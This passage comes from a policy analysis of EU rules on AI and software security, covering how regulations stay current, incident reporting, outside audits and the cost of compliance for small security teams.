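More importantly, a new model does not make a rule wrong. A requirement to report an attack within 24 hours means the same after GPT-6 as it did before GPT-4, though the amount of damage that occurs in those hours may have changed. The count also leaves out older law that already applies. California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face attack, partly under the doctrine of public nuisance, which is far older than computers. The state did not have to wait for a new statute to sue, although courts may take years to decide such a case.

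The table also doesn't show what companies do before a deadline. Lewis Silkin advises its clients not to wait because of the postponement, since risk management and documentation take a long time to build. Companies that follow this advice will be safer before 2027, but those that stop work until the last year will gain nothing from the law, even though it has already been passed.

### Keeping a rule current

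Scheduled reviews are the simplest remedy. Both EU laws provide for full evaluations every four years, which is slow compared with the pace of the attacks. The Omnibus shows that the EU can amend a law in about eight months, but its main effect on Article 15 was to postpone it, and the meaning of "appropriate" is no clearer. A review also lets opponents of a rule, as well as those who wrote it, push for changes.

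Standards bodies have so far been the slow part of the process, although leaving the detail to them should be quicker because they can revise a document without reopening the law. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together. Orrick expects this to spare companies from following two sets, but it also gives more work to bodies that were already late. The power to change the computing threshold looks more practical, since the Commission has to revise only one number.

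Incident reports do not require anyone to predict the next attack, and they could fill gaps in the lists of exploited flaws. But they also give authorities details of flaws that may have no fix yet, and those details could leak, as they did with the PHP flaws. Such a leak would do less harm than one during an embargo, because at least one attacker already knows the flaw.

Outside auditors can test whether a company's controls work, including controls that no law describes. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope so narrow that it excludes the serious risks. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from a requirement for accredited auditors, but the Accord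 does leave these matters undefined. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline.

Audits also go out of date. A company that installs each of LiteLLM's weekly releases would install about 52 between annual audits. Desai describes a new service for AI agents that repeats its technical tests every quarter, which would leave about 13 releases between tests. When software changes this quickly, an auditor learns more from checking how the company approves and reverses updates than from examining the version running that day.

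Incident reporting has the strongest claim to come first among these remedies. It needs no agreed measure of good security, and the reports would show which attacks standards should address. It cannot replace the other remedies, because it begins only after someone has been attacked.

### Reports that compete with repairs

Compliance work can take up time that security staff would otherwise spend securing systems. The problem is worst during an attack, when the first reports are due. If an attack exploits a flaw in an EU software company's product, disrupts the company's own service and exposes personal data, the company may have to file three reports under the Cyber Resilience Act, three under the EU's network-security law and one under data protection law. If each takes three hours, the seven reports would take 21 hours, or about a tenth of the 200 hours that a five-person security team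 works in a 40-hour week. Lawyers could write some of the reports, but they would need the security staff to tell them what happened.

There is little direct evidence that this displaces security work. The reporting duty is only a few months old, and no study seems to have compared how quickly the same teams fixed flaws before and after such a duty began. Figures for hours spent on compliance would not settle the question, because they do not show what staff would otherwise have done.

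Some compliance work also improves security. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to keep a list of the components in their software. A maker with a good list could have quickly found out that its copy of vLLM contained the faulty FFmpeg decoder. Other compliance work, such as writing a risk assessment that nobody consults again, can take just as long without improving security.

The EU has taken steps to reduce this burden. A second omnibus, still in the legislative process, is meant to streamline its rules on cybersecurity and data. The AI Act amendments extend simplified paperwork to companies with fewer than 750 employees, subject to financial limits. Desai likewise warns that if assessments cost too much for smaller developers, parts of the market will go unassessed. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, small companies still have to report, but they face no fine if their warning misses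 the 24-hour deadline, so a small team can spend the first day stopping the attack.
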